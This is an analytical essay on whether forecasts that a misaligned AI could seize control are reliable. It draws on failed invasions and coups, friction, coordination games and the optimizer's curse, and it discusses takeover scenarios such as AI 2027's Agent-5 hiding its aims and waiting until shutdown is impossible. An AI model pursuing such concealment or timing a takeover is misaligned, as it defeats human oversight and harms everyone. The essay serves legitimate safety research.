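# Attacks and seizures of power that were expected to succeed and failed, and what they imply for AI takeover

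## The question, and which cases bear on it

On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union with about three million soldiers. Hitler and his generals meant to destroy the Red Army in the west of the country and win the war in one summer. By December their armies had stalled outside Moscow, short of winter clothing, and a Soviet counter-offensive pushed them back. The war in the east went on for more than three years and ended with Germany's surrender in Berlin.

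The Germans who planned the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union had beaten France in six weeks the year before, and they were sure of winning again. Other attackers and plotters have also held a real advantage, judged success close to certain, and failed. Outsiders often shared their confidence. Why did they fail, and would the same causes hold back an AI that tried to seize control of the world and could forecast and plan far better than any human staff?

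Some writers on AI safety argue that people could lose control of the future well before anything visible happens. One version of the argument places the loss at the moment when an AI could first take over if it tried. But judging that a takeover could succeed is a forecast, and able people have been badly wrong when they made that forecast about their own attacks.

### Terms

The 1941 invasion was a *decisive attack*, meaning that the attacker intended it to settle the contest by itself, before the defender could recover. Seizures of power inside a state are often similar. In a *coup*, also called a putsch, the military or other insiders of the state openly and illegally try to remove the head of government. In a *self-coup*, a leader already in office illegally seizes more power, for instance by dissolving parliament without the authority to do so. In all of these, someone chooses when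 to act, risks a great deal on one attempt, and has to predict how other people will respond.

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, separates misalignment from "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended although its goals are not at fault. A pure malfunction can do great damage, but it involves no plan to compare with those of a general staff or a junta.

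*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Policy documents more often use the looser phrase "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) uses it for a hypothetical state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. Definitions differ on whether people might regain control. As Stix and colleagues point out, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. If an AI operated outside human control for a month before engineers shut it down, that might count as a loss of control in the European sense, but it would not be a takeover, because any control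 the AI gained did not last. The historical cases are relevant only because an attempted AI takeover could fail.

The *point of no return* is the time after which people can no longer prevent the takeover, whether or not anything visible has happened.

### The day control is lost

The idea that this point matters more than the takeover itself comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The essay starts from career advice. People who want to reduce the risk from AI ask how many years they have, since a doctorate or a slow rise through an institution is a poor choice if its benefits come too late. Kokotajlo answered that they should count the years until they can no longer reduce the risk significantly. That may happen long before AIs give orders and hold a monopoly on violence.

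He gave three examples:

- A superhuman AI agent exists and its developers still have it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other groups will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The conquest may take years, but the outcome is already fixed.
- Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than the methods for making them safe, and so much money depends on them that nobody can win the political fight to slow down.
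- AI is still unimpressive except at persuasion, and persuasion tools have wrecked public reasoning to the point where no government or company will take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about existential risks in general, that the time to focus on is when people can still act. Kokotajlo conceded that influence might decline gradually over several years instead of disappearing in a day. His definition also depends on who "we" are, since a government with the power to close data centres and a graduate student would reach the point of no return at different times.

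Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts the critical moment even earlier. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he describes a transition that people would find hard to perceive, when the time left until AI reaches the loss-of-control level becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says most of the people he talks to think we have already passed it. He is reporting their opinions, and nobody has measured either length of time.

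A stronger claim than any so far is that human control ends as soon as a misaligned AI could succeed at a takeover, even if it waits. In Kokotajlo's second and third examples, no AI with that ability need exist. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) is the closest careful treatment of this claim. He examines the common saying that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", and ties the phrase to the first point at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From that point on, people's safety from such an AI depends on its motives, whereas any earlier attempt would fail.

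Carlsmith does not go so far as to say that control is then lost. An AI with such an advantage might not want to use it, and he allows that the default path could turn out to be safe even if nobody could know so in advance. The stronger claim also requires that the AI is misaligned and would use its advantage. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI could win against the combined forces of the entire world if something pointed it toward that goal, and that anyone who believes this already has reason enough to worry about misaligned AI.

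Stix and colleagues describe much the same situation but do not count control as already lost. Their "state of vulnerability" is one in which an AI has, or could get for itself, enough access, resources and capability to cause a loss of control once misalignment or malfunction provides the catalyst. They think most paths from there eventually lead to disaster, but that safeguards and monitoring might contain the danger, and that society's task would be to keep it contained. They therefore disagree with the stronger claim, on which the outcome is already settled when an AI could win but has not yet moved.

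Who has to take part in the takeover also matters. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases. One AI agent might be able to take over without help from any other. Several might be able to take over together, and be able to coordinate to do it. Or AI agents might disempower people without coordinating, because many of them sought power within a short period, or within a long one. Carlsmith thinks people can and should prevent the one-agent case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single system. He finds the coordinated case harder to avoid, since the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI is with other powerful AIs, which might then join it. He also says that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. Coups and invasions therefore resemble the coordinated case much more than the one-agent case. Their leaders had to predict whether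 thousands of people would obey them, which is different from predicting their own actions.

### The objection from history

Against the stronger claim one can set out the objection as follows.

1. On the stronger claim, human control ends once an attempt by a misaligned AI would succeed.
2. Nobody can observe in advance that an attempt would succeed. Somebody has to forecast it, whether the AI itself, its developers or outsiders.
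3. Able planners have forecast success with near certainty for attacks and coups that then failed.
4. Forecasts about an AI takeover are open to the same kinds of error.

Therefore a forecast that an AI could take over does not establish that people have lost control.

The argument applies only where the date depends on an AI's ability to win. It does not apply to Kokotajlo's second and third examples, in which people run out of political means and no attack needs to succeed. The argument's third premise is documented historical fact. The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, which a defender of the stronger claim has most reason to dispute, since the planners in the historical record were all human.

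A defender can also reply that the stronger claim is about whether the AI would win, not whether anyone predicts that it would. If it would win, humans have already lost control. Whether this reply works depends on which of two complaints the objector is making, and people discussing the subject often fail to distinguish them.

**(a) Misjudgement.** Judgements that an attack will succeed are often wrong. A planner may put the chance of success at 95 per cent when a better-informed judge would have put it at 60. The defender's reply is somewhat persuasive here, because a mistaken forecast doesn't change whether an attack would succeed. But if nobody can tell when an attack would succeed, the stronger claim no longer provides a date that anyone can use.

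**(b) Chance.** Even a real advantage gives only a probability of success. If a planner correctly puts the chance at 80 per cent, one such attempt in five still fails. On this version, there may be no fact that "it would succeed" for the defender to appeal to. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that whether an agent can take over is not a yes-or-no matter, at least from that agent's own point of view, and that there might be no specific point at which some system gets a decisive advantage. There might instead, he writes, be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the one before. If their chances were 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent, one could say control was lost at any of the four, and the choice would partly depend on how one defined losing control.

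A better forecaster makes fewer misjudgements, but a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success can still fail. The forecaster may, however, find a plan with better odds or wait until the odds improve.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027. It judges this too risky because people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps giving officials excellent advice while its influence grows. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. In this story, the point of no return comes without an attack, and the AI never has to stake everything on a forecast that one would succeed. The scenario isn't evidence that a real system would be so patient, but it shows that the historical objection applies more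 to an AI that gambles on a single attack than to one that can wait.

The opposite guess is that an overconfident AI would come first. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), assumes many different leading AIs, no sudden leap in capability, and AIs about as willing to take risks as people are. The post argues that such systems would vary widely in how well they judge their own powers. One that wrongly believes it can take over would then probably exist before one that really can, and it would move first for fear of its rivals. AIs would need feedback to judge themselves well, and none would have had practice at fighting a war against humanity. The author puts the chance of something like this at over 10 per cent, but calls that a gut reaction. A commenter answers that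 training would weed out badly calibrated systems, which would for example lose money on the stock market, and that the effect depends on whether there are five such AIs or five hundred. The reply is fair for skills that markets test, but weaker for a kind of event that has never happened, such as a war between AI and humanity.

Developers can also misjudge whether an AI would succeed. If they release a system because they are confident that it could not take over, they are making the same sort of forecast about the same untested contest, and Carlsmith notes that relying on such a claim is itself a critical try. Anyone who cites 1941 as evidence that forecasts of victory are unreliable also has reason to doubt a forecast that an AI would be defeated.

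### Which cases count

Most failed attacks and coups have no bearing on AI takeover, because nobody had good reason to think they would work. A failed attempt is relevant if documents from the time, such as orders, diaries, letters or staff studies, show that its planners expected success. Supply plans can be better evidence than speeches, since a commander has reasons to sound confident in front of his troops, while a staff's request for ten weeks of fuel shows how long it expects to fight. Memoirs are not enough on their own, because their writers know how things ended and many want readers to believe they had doubts all along.

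The test is imperfect. Officers who doubt a plan may keep their doubts off paper when the ruler has already made up his mind, so the written record can show more confidence than the staff had. Conspirators write down as little as they can, which makes the evidence for coups thinner than the evidence for invasions. A list of future ministers found in a plotter's desk proves preparation, but it doesn't prove that the plotter expected to succeed. Planners have also rarely written down a probability of success, so "expected success" has to cover a range from a firm belief that the odds were good to a conviction that nothing could go wrong.

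This report records separately whether outside observers also expected the attack to succeed, but does not require it for inclusion. Planners may believe in a plan because they made it or because their careers depend on it. Foreign intelligence services and neutral journalists have other biases, but mostly not those two. When they also expected success, the planners' vanity cannot fully explain the failed prediction. Either everyone lacked the same facts, or the attacker's advantage was real and the less likely outcome occurred. When outsiders dismissed the plan from the start, the case is better evidence about wishful thinking than about the limits of forecasting. Because only failures are included, these cases cannot show how often confident attackers fail, which would require counting the successes as well.

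Desperate gambles do not count as attempts that were expected to succeed. The best-known example is the plot to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg carried a bomb in a briefcase into a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and left the room before it exploded. He and the other conspirators intended to use Valkyrie, an existing plan for putting down internal unrest, to take over Berlin with the Reserve Army. Hitler survived. That evening he spoke by telephone to Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion had sealed off the government quarter on the conspirators' orders, and Remer turned against them. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg and three others that night.

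Capable staff officers attempted a coup against Hitler on 20 July 1944, and it failed within a day. But the testimony does not suggest that they thought success likely. After the Allied landings in Normandy, Stauffenberg had asked whether there was still any point in going ahead. According to the postwar memoir of his fellow conspirator Fabian von Schlabrendorff, General Henning von Tresckow answered that they must make the attempt at any cost. Tresckow thought its practical purpose no longer mattered, and that the German resistance had to show the world and history that it had dared to act. Memoirs can be unreliable, and some of the plotters may have been more hopeful than Tresckow. Still, no evidence of the kind the test requires shows that the plotters generally expected to succeed.

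A failure is stronger evidence of overconfidence when the planner expected to succeed. Suppose a planner gives his plan a 95 per cent chance of success, but we suspect the true figure for such plans is 60. Failure has a 5 per cent chance if he is right and a 40 per cent chance if we are, so one failure multiplies the odds that he was overconfident by eight. If a conspirator instead says 10 per cent and we suspect 5, failure has a 90 per cent chance on his estimate and a 95 per cent chance on ours, so it barely changes the odds. The plotters of July 1944, for example, may have been good forecasters who judged that they would probably die and went ahead for reasons of honour.

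## Theory: why a plan judged certain can fail

A planner can give a plan a 95 per cent chance of success when its real chance is 60 per cent, without being vain or careless. He may have judged each step sensibly but never multiplied the probabilities together. He may have tested the plan against a defender who doesn't react, or lacked facts that the other side had good reason to hide. In a coup, the outcome can depend on what a few hundred officers believe about one another, which he may misjudge. And if he picked the most promising of ten plans, his estimate for it will be too high on average. People are also prone to overconfidence, but all five of these errors can occur without it.

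### Friction

"Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," wrote the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz in *On War*, published after he died in 1831. He compares war to a journey. Towards evening, a traveller has two stages left, four or five leagues with post-horses on the high road, and expects to cover them easily. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and a dark night, and he is glad to reach even a miserable lodging. He could have coped with any one of these ordinary obstacles alone.

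Clausewitz uses the word friction for the difficulties that accumulate in war, and says that no other idea explains so well how real war differs from war on paper. An army consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make this worse. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can make a three-hour march take eight. Friction occurs everywhere in an army, whereas in a machine it occurs at a few points where an engineer can find it. It also combines with chance, so that things happen which nobody could have calculated. A commander with an iron will can force his army through the obstacles, but Clausewitz warns that this also wears out the army.

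*Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) describes several military writers of the late eighteenth century who hoped to make war calculable, an idea Clausewitz opposed. One of them, Dietrich von Bülow, claimed in 1804 that if lines drawn from the two ends of an army's base to its objective met at 90 degrees or more, victory was as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. Two years later, Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstädt. Less than three weeks before those battles, Clausewitz had complained in a letter to his future wife that the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. The letter contains his earliest known use of the word "friction", which he used there to mean resistance from his own side.

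Clausewitz gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows the effect he described. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must work, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. An officer could truthfully report that each step was almost sure to work, even though the plan had about a 40 per cent chance of failing. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of working, the plan would still fail about one time in ten.

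The steps of a plan are rarely independent. One storm can ground the aircraft, bog down the lorries and delay the landing. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working. Multiplying those chances gives about 60 per cent for the whole plan. If every step depended only on the weather, they would all succeed or fail together, and the plan's chance would be 95 per cent. If half of each step's risk came from a shared cause that would ruin everything and half from separate accidents, the plan's chance would be about 75 per cent. Shared risks therefore make the plan safer than simple multiplication suggests, provided the figure for each step is right. But a single mistake can also make every figure wrong at once. A planner who underrates the enemy might give each step a 99 per cent chance when the true figure is 95, and so put the plan's chance at 90 per cent when it is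 really 60. Multiplication works even when the steps are not independent if each figure is the chance that a step works given that all the earlier ones have.

Second attempts matter even more. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same 95 per cent chance, a step fails for good only once in 400 attempts, and the plan succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time. Raising every step to 99 per cent without retries would help less. If he can repair only half of the failures, the plan succeeds 78 per cent of the time. Attacks that rely on surprise tend to allow few second attempts. If troops fail to take a bridge at dawn, the garrison will be alert when they try again at noon.

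In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with the most advanced equipment of its day drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Watts, a defence analyst and former US Air Force officer, judges that the coalition still met about as much friction as the Germans had in conquering France in 1940. On the second and third nights of the war, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. Iraqi anti-aircraft guns and missiles forced other pilots above 10,000 feet, where they could not reliably hit small targets with unguided bombs. By the fourth day of the ground offensive, the coalition's commander did not know where his leading units were. Watts used this evidence to dispute the view of some American officers of the 1990s, who expected sensors and computer networks to let commanders see everything on a battlefield.

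Yet the Germans won quickly in 1940, as did the coalition in 1991. Watts argues that the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' friction. Far more went wrong for Iraq than for the coalition. Iraq's air force lost 33 aircraft in air combat and is thought to have shot down one. An attack can therefore succeed despite friction, but friction ruins it when the planners have underrated their own or overrated the defender's. Watts admits that nobody has found a way to measure both sides' friction on a common scale. Without such a measure, inferring from a defeat that the loser had more friction doesn't explain the defeat.

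Watts holds that technology can change the forms friction takes but cannot abolish it. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (Gardner 2024) argues that new sensors, networks, computers and autonomous systems seem to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others, and may introduce new ones. Satellite navigation, for example, keeps a column from getting lost in fog, but a column that relies on it can get lost when the enemy jams the signal. Some of the causes on Watts's list, such as fear and exhaustion, come from having people do the fighting, but the weather and the enemy's decisions would remain even if machines did all of it.

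### An opponent who replies

Unlike the weather, a defender responds to the attacker's plan. Clausewitz defines war as "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale", and a duellist rehearses his thrust without the opponent who will parry it. Before an attack, a staff can check its plan against the defender's known positions, habits and standing orders. Once the attack begins, the defender learns where and how he is being attacked and looks for the most damaging reply. An officer on the attacker's staff can play the defender in a war game beforehand, but he knows only what his own side knows, and the game prepares the attackers for the defender's reply only if he thinks of it too.

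Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of success if the defender carries on as before and a 40 per cent chance if the defender finds the best reply. A planner who thinks the defender has a one in ten chance of finding it will estimate the plan's chance of success at 85 per cent. If the defender actually has an even chance of finding it, the true figure is 65 per cent. The planner's estimate is then 20 points too high, even if he is right about the terrain, the weather, his own troops and the effect of either response.

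A defender can sometimes thwart a plan simply by retreating. The coalition won the Gulf War easily but missed one of its main military objectives, destroying Iraq's best troops, the Republican Guard, partly because the Iraqis withdrew. The coalition planned for Marines to hold the Iraqis in the east while armoured corps swung round from the west, and allowed seven to ten days for the western attack. Watts writes that key ground commanders believed the Iraqis would stand and fight. Instead, the Iraqis began a general withdrawal on the second night of the ground offensive. Bad weather, slow coordination and a plan built around keeping units in step prevented the coalition from catching them all. In October 1994, Republican Guard units that had escaped threatened Kuwait again, and American troops returned to the Gulf.

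A reply can also take years. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before it went into operation. The raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But the Iraqis concluded that reactors for making plutonium are large, fixed targets, so they switched to enriching uranium and designed the new programme to survive air attack. They pursued three enrichment methods at once and concealed the work with dispersed sites, decoy buildings and front companies. In the final days of the Gulf War in 1991, coalition planners had identified fewer than half of Iraq's nuclear sites.

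Planners want a decisive attack because even a good response can't save a defender who has already lost. If the attack isn't decisive, the attacker is left badly placed because he planned little for what comes next.

Defenders do not always make their best reply, though. They may panic, misread what is happening or lack the means to do what they should. A planner who always assumed a perfect opponent would hardly ever attack, and would miss some attacks that would have worked. He needs to estimate how likely the defender is to find a good reply in time, and the defender's past conduct may be a poor guide if nobody has attacked him in this way before.

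### Hidden strength and resolve

Others deliberately hide some of what a planner needs to know. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He began by asking why two sides ever fight, since war is costly and both would do better to agree in advance on the settlement that the fighting will eventually produce.

Two people can share $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each is certain of winning, war seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

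If one side estimates its chance of winning at *p* and the other estimates its own at *r*, they will accept no less than 100*p* − 20 and 100*r* − 20 dollars respectively. A settlement can satisfy both only if *p* + *r* is no more than 1.4. Two sides who each think they have a 65 per cent chance can still settle, but at 75 per cent each they cannot. If no draw is possible, the true chances add up to 1, so whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1, at least one side has overestimated its chances.

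Fearon considers three reasons why intelligent leaders might disagree so much about how a war would go. Nationalist emotion may sway their judgment, or war may be so hard to predict that two competent staffs reach different estimates. Neither of these explanations fits a strict definition of rationality, under which two people with the same information should reach the same estimate. The third explanation is that leaders have different information, because each government knows things about its own weapons, plans and willingness to suffer that the other does not.

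The two governments could end their disagreement by honestly sharing what they know, but each has reasons to mislead. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that a first strike will work. Its rival knows this and discounts whatever it says. To be believed, a government has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and such steps make war more likely.

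Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew more because their intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in north-east Asia and they had watched their own army improve over the previous decade. They could not have talked the Russians out of their confidence, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they meant to win might have spoiled the plan. Japan attacked and won, so the confident forecast that failed was the defender's.

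An attacker can be caught in the same way. In late January 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered probing attacks from Kuwait towards Saudi Arabia, assuming that his troops could move at night despite the coalition's aircraft. According to Watts, an American radar aircraft detected at least two brigades on the roads, and air strikes stopped them before they reached the border. Saddam's estimate of the coalition's strength was too low because it left out the coalition's ability to detect troops in the dark.

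Fearon's model explains why wars start, which is not quite the same as why confident attacks fail. He concedes that the theoretical logic of concealing military capabilities "has not been worked out". Hidden information can make a leader wrong, but it should not make a fully rational leader certain, because he would know that his enemy was hiding something and lower his own estimate accordingly. To be certain, a leader must also forget how much he cannot see. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's argument, contends that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly random. If so, a historian who knew exactly what each side had hidden could explain why war was possible in a given year but not why it happened.

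### Coups and the choice of side

People who plot a coup don't know which of their colleagues will support it. They cannot ask every garrison commander where he stands, because one of them would report the question. Even honest answers might not help much, since what an officer does on the day depends on what he expects the other officers to do.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by making the same choice as everyone else. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts his theory with two more familiar views of a coup, as a battle that the stronger force wins and as an election that the more popular side wins. In Singh's account, neither strength nor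 popularity directly decides the outcome. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup in progress has a chance, and that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that officers told Singh they had gone with the likely winner whatever their politics.

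Suppose two garrisons are equally strong. The northern commander would prefer the coup to succeed and the southern commander would prefer the government to survive, but both care most about not fighting each other. The first number in each cell of the table shows how good the outcome is for the northern commander, and the second shows the same for the southern commander. The numbers are illustrative.

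| | Southern garrison joins the coup | Southern garrison stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **Northern garrison joins the coup** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Northern garrison stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither commander would gain by changing his own choice alone. There are two here. If both join, the southern commander is unhappy with the coup, but he would be worse off resisting it by himself. If both stay loyal, the northern commander is disappointed, but he would be worse off rebelling by himself. (There is also an equilibrium in which each leaves his choice partly to chance, and in it they end up on opposite sides slightly more than half the time.)

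The southern commander joins the coup if he thinks the northern garrison is more than 60 per cent likely to join, because joining is then worth more to him on average than staying loyal. The northern commander wants the coup, but he stays loyal if he thinks the south is less than 40 per cent likely to join. Someone who knew exactly what both men wanted and how strong both garrisons were could not predict the outcome from the table without also knowing what each man believed about the other. Those beliefs can change within an hour if the radio announces that the army has taken over, or if the president appears on television unharmed.

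Singh finds a strong correlation between plotters' success and their ability to appear in control and bound to win. This fits his theory but doesn't prove it, because plotters with the stronger force will also find it easier to seize a radio station and look like winners. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect strength. The two explanations' predictions differ most when a weak group controls the broadcasts or a strong group does not.

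Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, adds the effect of history to a similar model. Officers in the model want to join a coup only if others do. When a regime has survived earlier attempts, everyone knows it is fairly strong and knows that everyone else knows it. The officers may then refuse to join however much they come to dislike the regime, because none expects the others to join. So a plotter who correctly senses that the whole officer corps is discontented may still get no support.

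None of this shows that plotters usually feel certain. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza models them as striking as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of being hanged. If they value power about as much as they fear hanging, they strike once that chance passes one half, and Capozza argues that this is why roughly half of coups succeed. On this view, many failed coups were gambles that the plotters knew had near-even odds, so a mistaken forecast isn't needed to explain them. The model is theoretical and cannot show what any particular plotter believed.

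### The optimizer's curse

Staffs usually compare several plans and recommend the one they rate highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a plan chosen this way does worse on average than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated chance of success can make a staff overconfident, even if its individual estimates do not lean towards optimism. Suppose two plans each have a true 60 per cent chance of success, and the staff's estimate for each is equally likely to be 70 or 50. There are four equally likely pairs of estimates. The higher estimate is 70 in three of them and 50 in the fourth, where both estimates are too low. If the staff always recommends the plan with the higher estimate, the estimate for the recommended plan will average 65 per cent, but the plan will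 still succeed only 60 per cent of the time. The 5-point gap arises because the higher of the two estimates is more likely to be too high than too low.

The effect grows with the number of plans. Suppose every plan has the same true chance of success, *m*, and each estimate is *m* plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The highest of *n* estimates then averages *m* + *s* × *k*, where *k* is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten plans, *k* is 1.54. If the true chance is 60 per cent and the standard deviation of the errors is 10 percentage points, the estimate for the chosen plan averages 60 + 10 × 1.54, or about 75 per cent.

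| Plans compared | *k* | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Its true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 66% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 68% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85% | 60% |

A diligent staff that examines a hundred plans therefore overestimates its chosen plan by more than a lazy staff that examines three, if the plans are equally good and the diligent staff judges each one no more accurately.

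Real plans are not equally good, and when one is far better than its rivals, the staff will usually choose it on merit. The curse then shrinks, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In a 2007 correction to their article, they reported that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. So if three plans' true chances of success were 10 points apart, the staff would overestimate the chance of its chosen plan by about 5 points on average, and would pick the best plan 73 per cent of the time. If the gaps were 20 points, it would still overestimate by about 2 points.

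An error shared by all ten plans, such as a mistaken view of the enemy's morale, raises or lowers every estimate together and gives no plan an advantage over the others. When half of the variance of the errors is shared, the overestimate from choosing among the ten plans falls from 15 points to about 11. But the shared error remains, and comparing the plans won't reveal it.

Waiting for a good moment can have the same effect as choosing among plans. Suppose a planner reassesses one plan every month and attacks when his estimated chance of success first passes 90 per cent. He may have reached that figure because the odds improved or because he happened to overestimate them by a wide margin that month, and he cannot easily tell which.

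As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version, the staff starts from the average success rate of plans of this kind and moves only part of the way towards its own estimate. It moves further when the plans' true chances vary more relative to the staff's errors. Suppose such plans succeed 60 per cent of the time on average, and their true chances vary about as much as the staff's errors do. The staff should then move halfway, so that an estimate of 75 per cent becomes 67.5. If the plans are all equally good, as in the table, it should stay at 60. The method needs a reasonable figure for how often such plans work. Someone preparing an attack unlike any before it may have to guess that figure, and an optimistic guess restores much of the error.

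### What a planner could put right

The optimizer's curse is an error in the planner's estimates. Planners who know roughly how often such plans succeed, and how far their own estimates tend to miss, can correct it without learning anything new about the enemy. But correcting the estimate doesn't make the plan more likely to succeed. If ten plans each have a 60 percent chance of success, the one that looks best will still fail four times in ten.

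Friction, the defender's freedom to reply, the enemy's secrets and the two equilibria of a coup are features of the situation. They lead to error only when a planner leaves them out, for instance by never multiplying together his steps' chances of success or by assuming that what he hasn't seen isn't there. Including them corrects his estimate, but to improve his odds he has to change the plan. He can allow time for second attempts, take the radio station before the palace, or gather intelligence for another year.

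Secrets are the easiest of these to uncover, because a hidden tank division already exists and a good enough spy can find it. The decisions of a defending general or garrison commander are harder, because he may not have made them by the eve of the attack, in which case the planner can only predict them.

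## The German offensives of 1914 and 1941, and Pearl Harbor

In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, and in 1941 it planned to defeat the Soviet Union in about three months. Its armies won most of the early battles in both campaigns and took huge areas of land, but then lost the chance of a quick victory. Japan's raid on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 did more damage, with fewer Japanese losses, than many of its planners had expected, but it brought on a long war that Japan could not win.

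### Germany against France, 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. The German general staff thought Russia would need many weeks to assemble its army because the country was vast and short of railways. So in August 1914 Germany sent seven of its eight armies west to beat France first and left one to hold East Prussia. The right wing, the strongest part of the western force, was to march through Belgium to avoid the French border fortresses, then swing south behind the French army. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the general staff, had told his Austrian counterpart that he hoped to finish with France six weeks after operations began, or at least to be far enough ahead by then to move his main forces east. The remark comes from the Austrian's memoirs, but the deployment supports it, since leaving one army to face Russia made sense only if reinforcements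 would arrive within weeks.

Moltke was less sure than this timetable suggests. In 1905, before he took the post, he told Kaiser Wilhelm II that no single battle would settle a war with France, and that even a victorious Germany would end it exhausted. He later dropped the idea of marching through the Netherlands as well as Belgium, partly because a neutral Netherlands could keep importing goods for Germany in a long war. In late July 1914 he warned the chancellor that a general war would ruin the civilisation of most of Europe for decades. He still pressed for war, because Russia was rearming and he thought Germany's chances would get worse every year. He may have believed only that they were better in 1914 than they would be later.

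Historians also disagree about what the plan was. In the winter of 1905–06, Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, wrote a memorandum in which the right wing would march around the far side of Paris. After the war, former staff officers said this plan would have brought victory if Moltke had not weakened the right wing. Gerhard Ritter, who published the memorandum in 1956, thought it had been a reckless gamble from the start. In 1999 Terence Zuber, a former US Army officer, argued that there had never been a Schlieffen Plan. Because the memorandum relied on divisions that Germany did not have, he thought Schlieffen had written it to argue for a bigger army. Terence Holmes, Annika Mombauer and others replied that Schlieffen had seriously meant to march through Belgium in strength, and most specialists still trace the 1914 deployment to his ideas. The argument has lasted partly because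 bombing destroyed much of the German army's archive in 1945. Whatever Schlieffen intended, Moltke committed most of the army to beating France quickly.

Outside opinion was more divided in 1914 than in 1941. Many people in every country expected a short war, but not necessarily a German victory. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, expected his own offensives to succeed. Lord Kitchener, who became Britain's war minister on 5 August, told the cabinet to prepare for a three-year war.

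For three weeks the Germans did very well. They took the last fort at Liège on 16 August and entered Brussels on the 20th. French attacks in Lorraine and the Ardennes failed, with about 27,000 French soldiers killed on 22 August alone, and the French and British armies in the north began a long retreat. By 25 August the head of operations at German headquarters believed that Germany had already won the decisive battle. Moltke took two army corps from the right wing and sent them by train to East Prussia, where the Russians had attacked sooner than expected. The corps arrived after the Germans there had already won. In early September the German First Army was about 40 kilometres from Paris, and the French government had left for Bordeaux. But Moltke was uneasy. He told a visitor on 4 September that if his armies had really beaten the French, they ought to have had far more prisoners.

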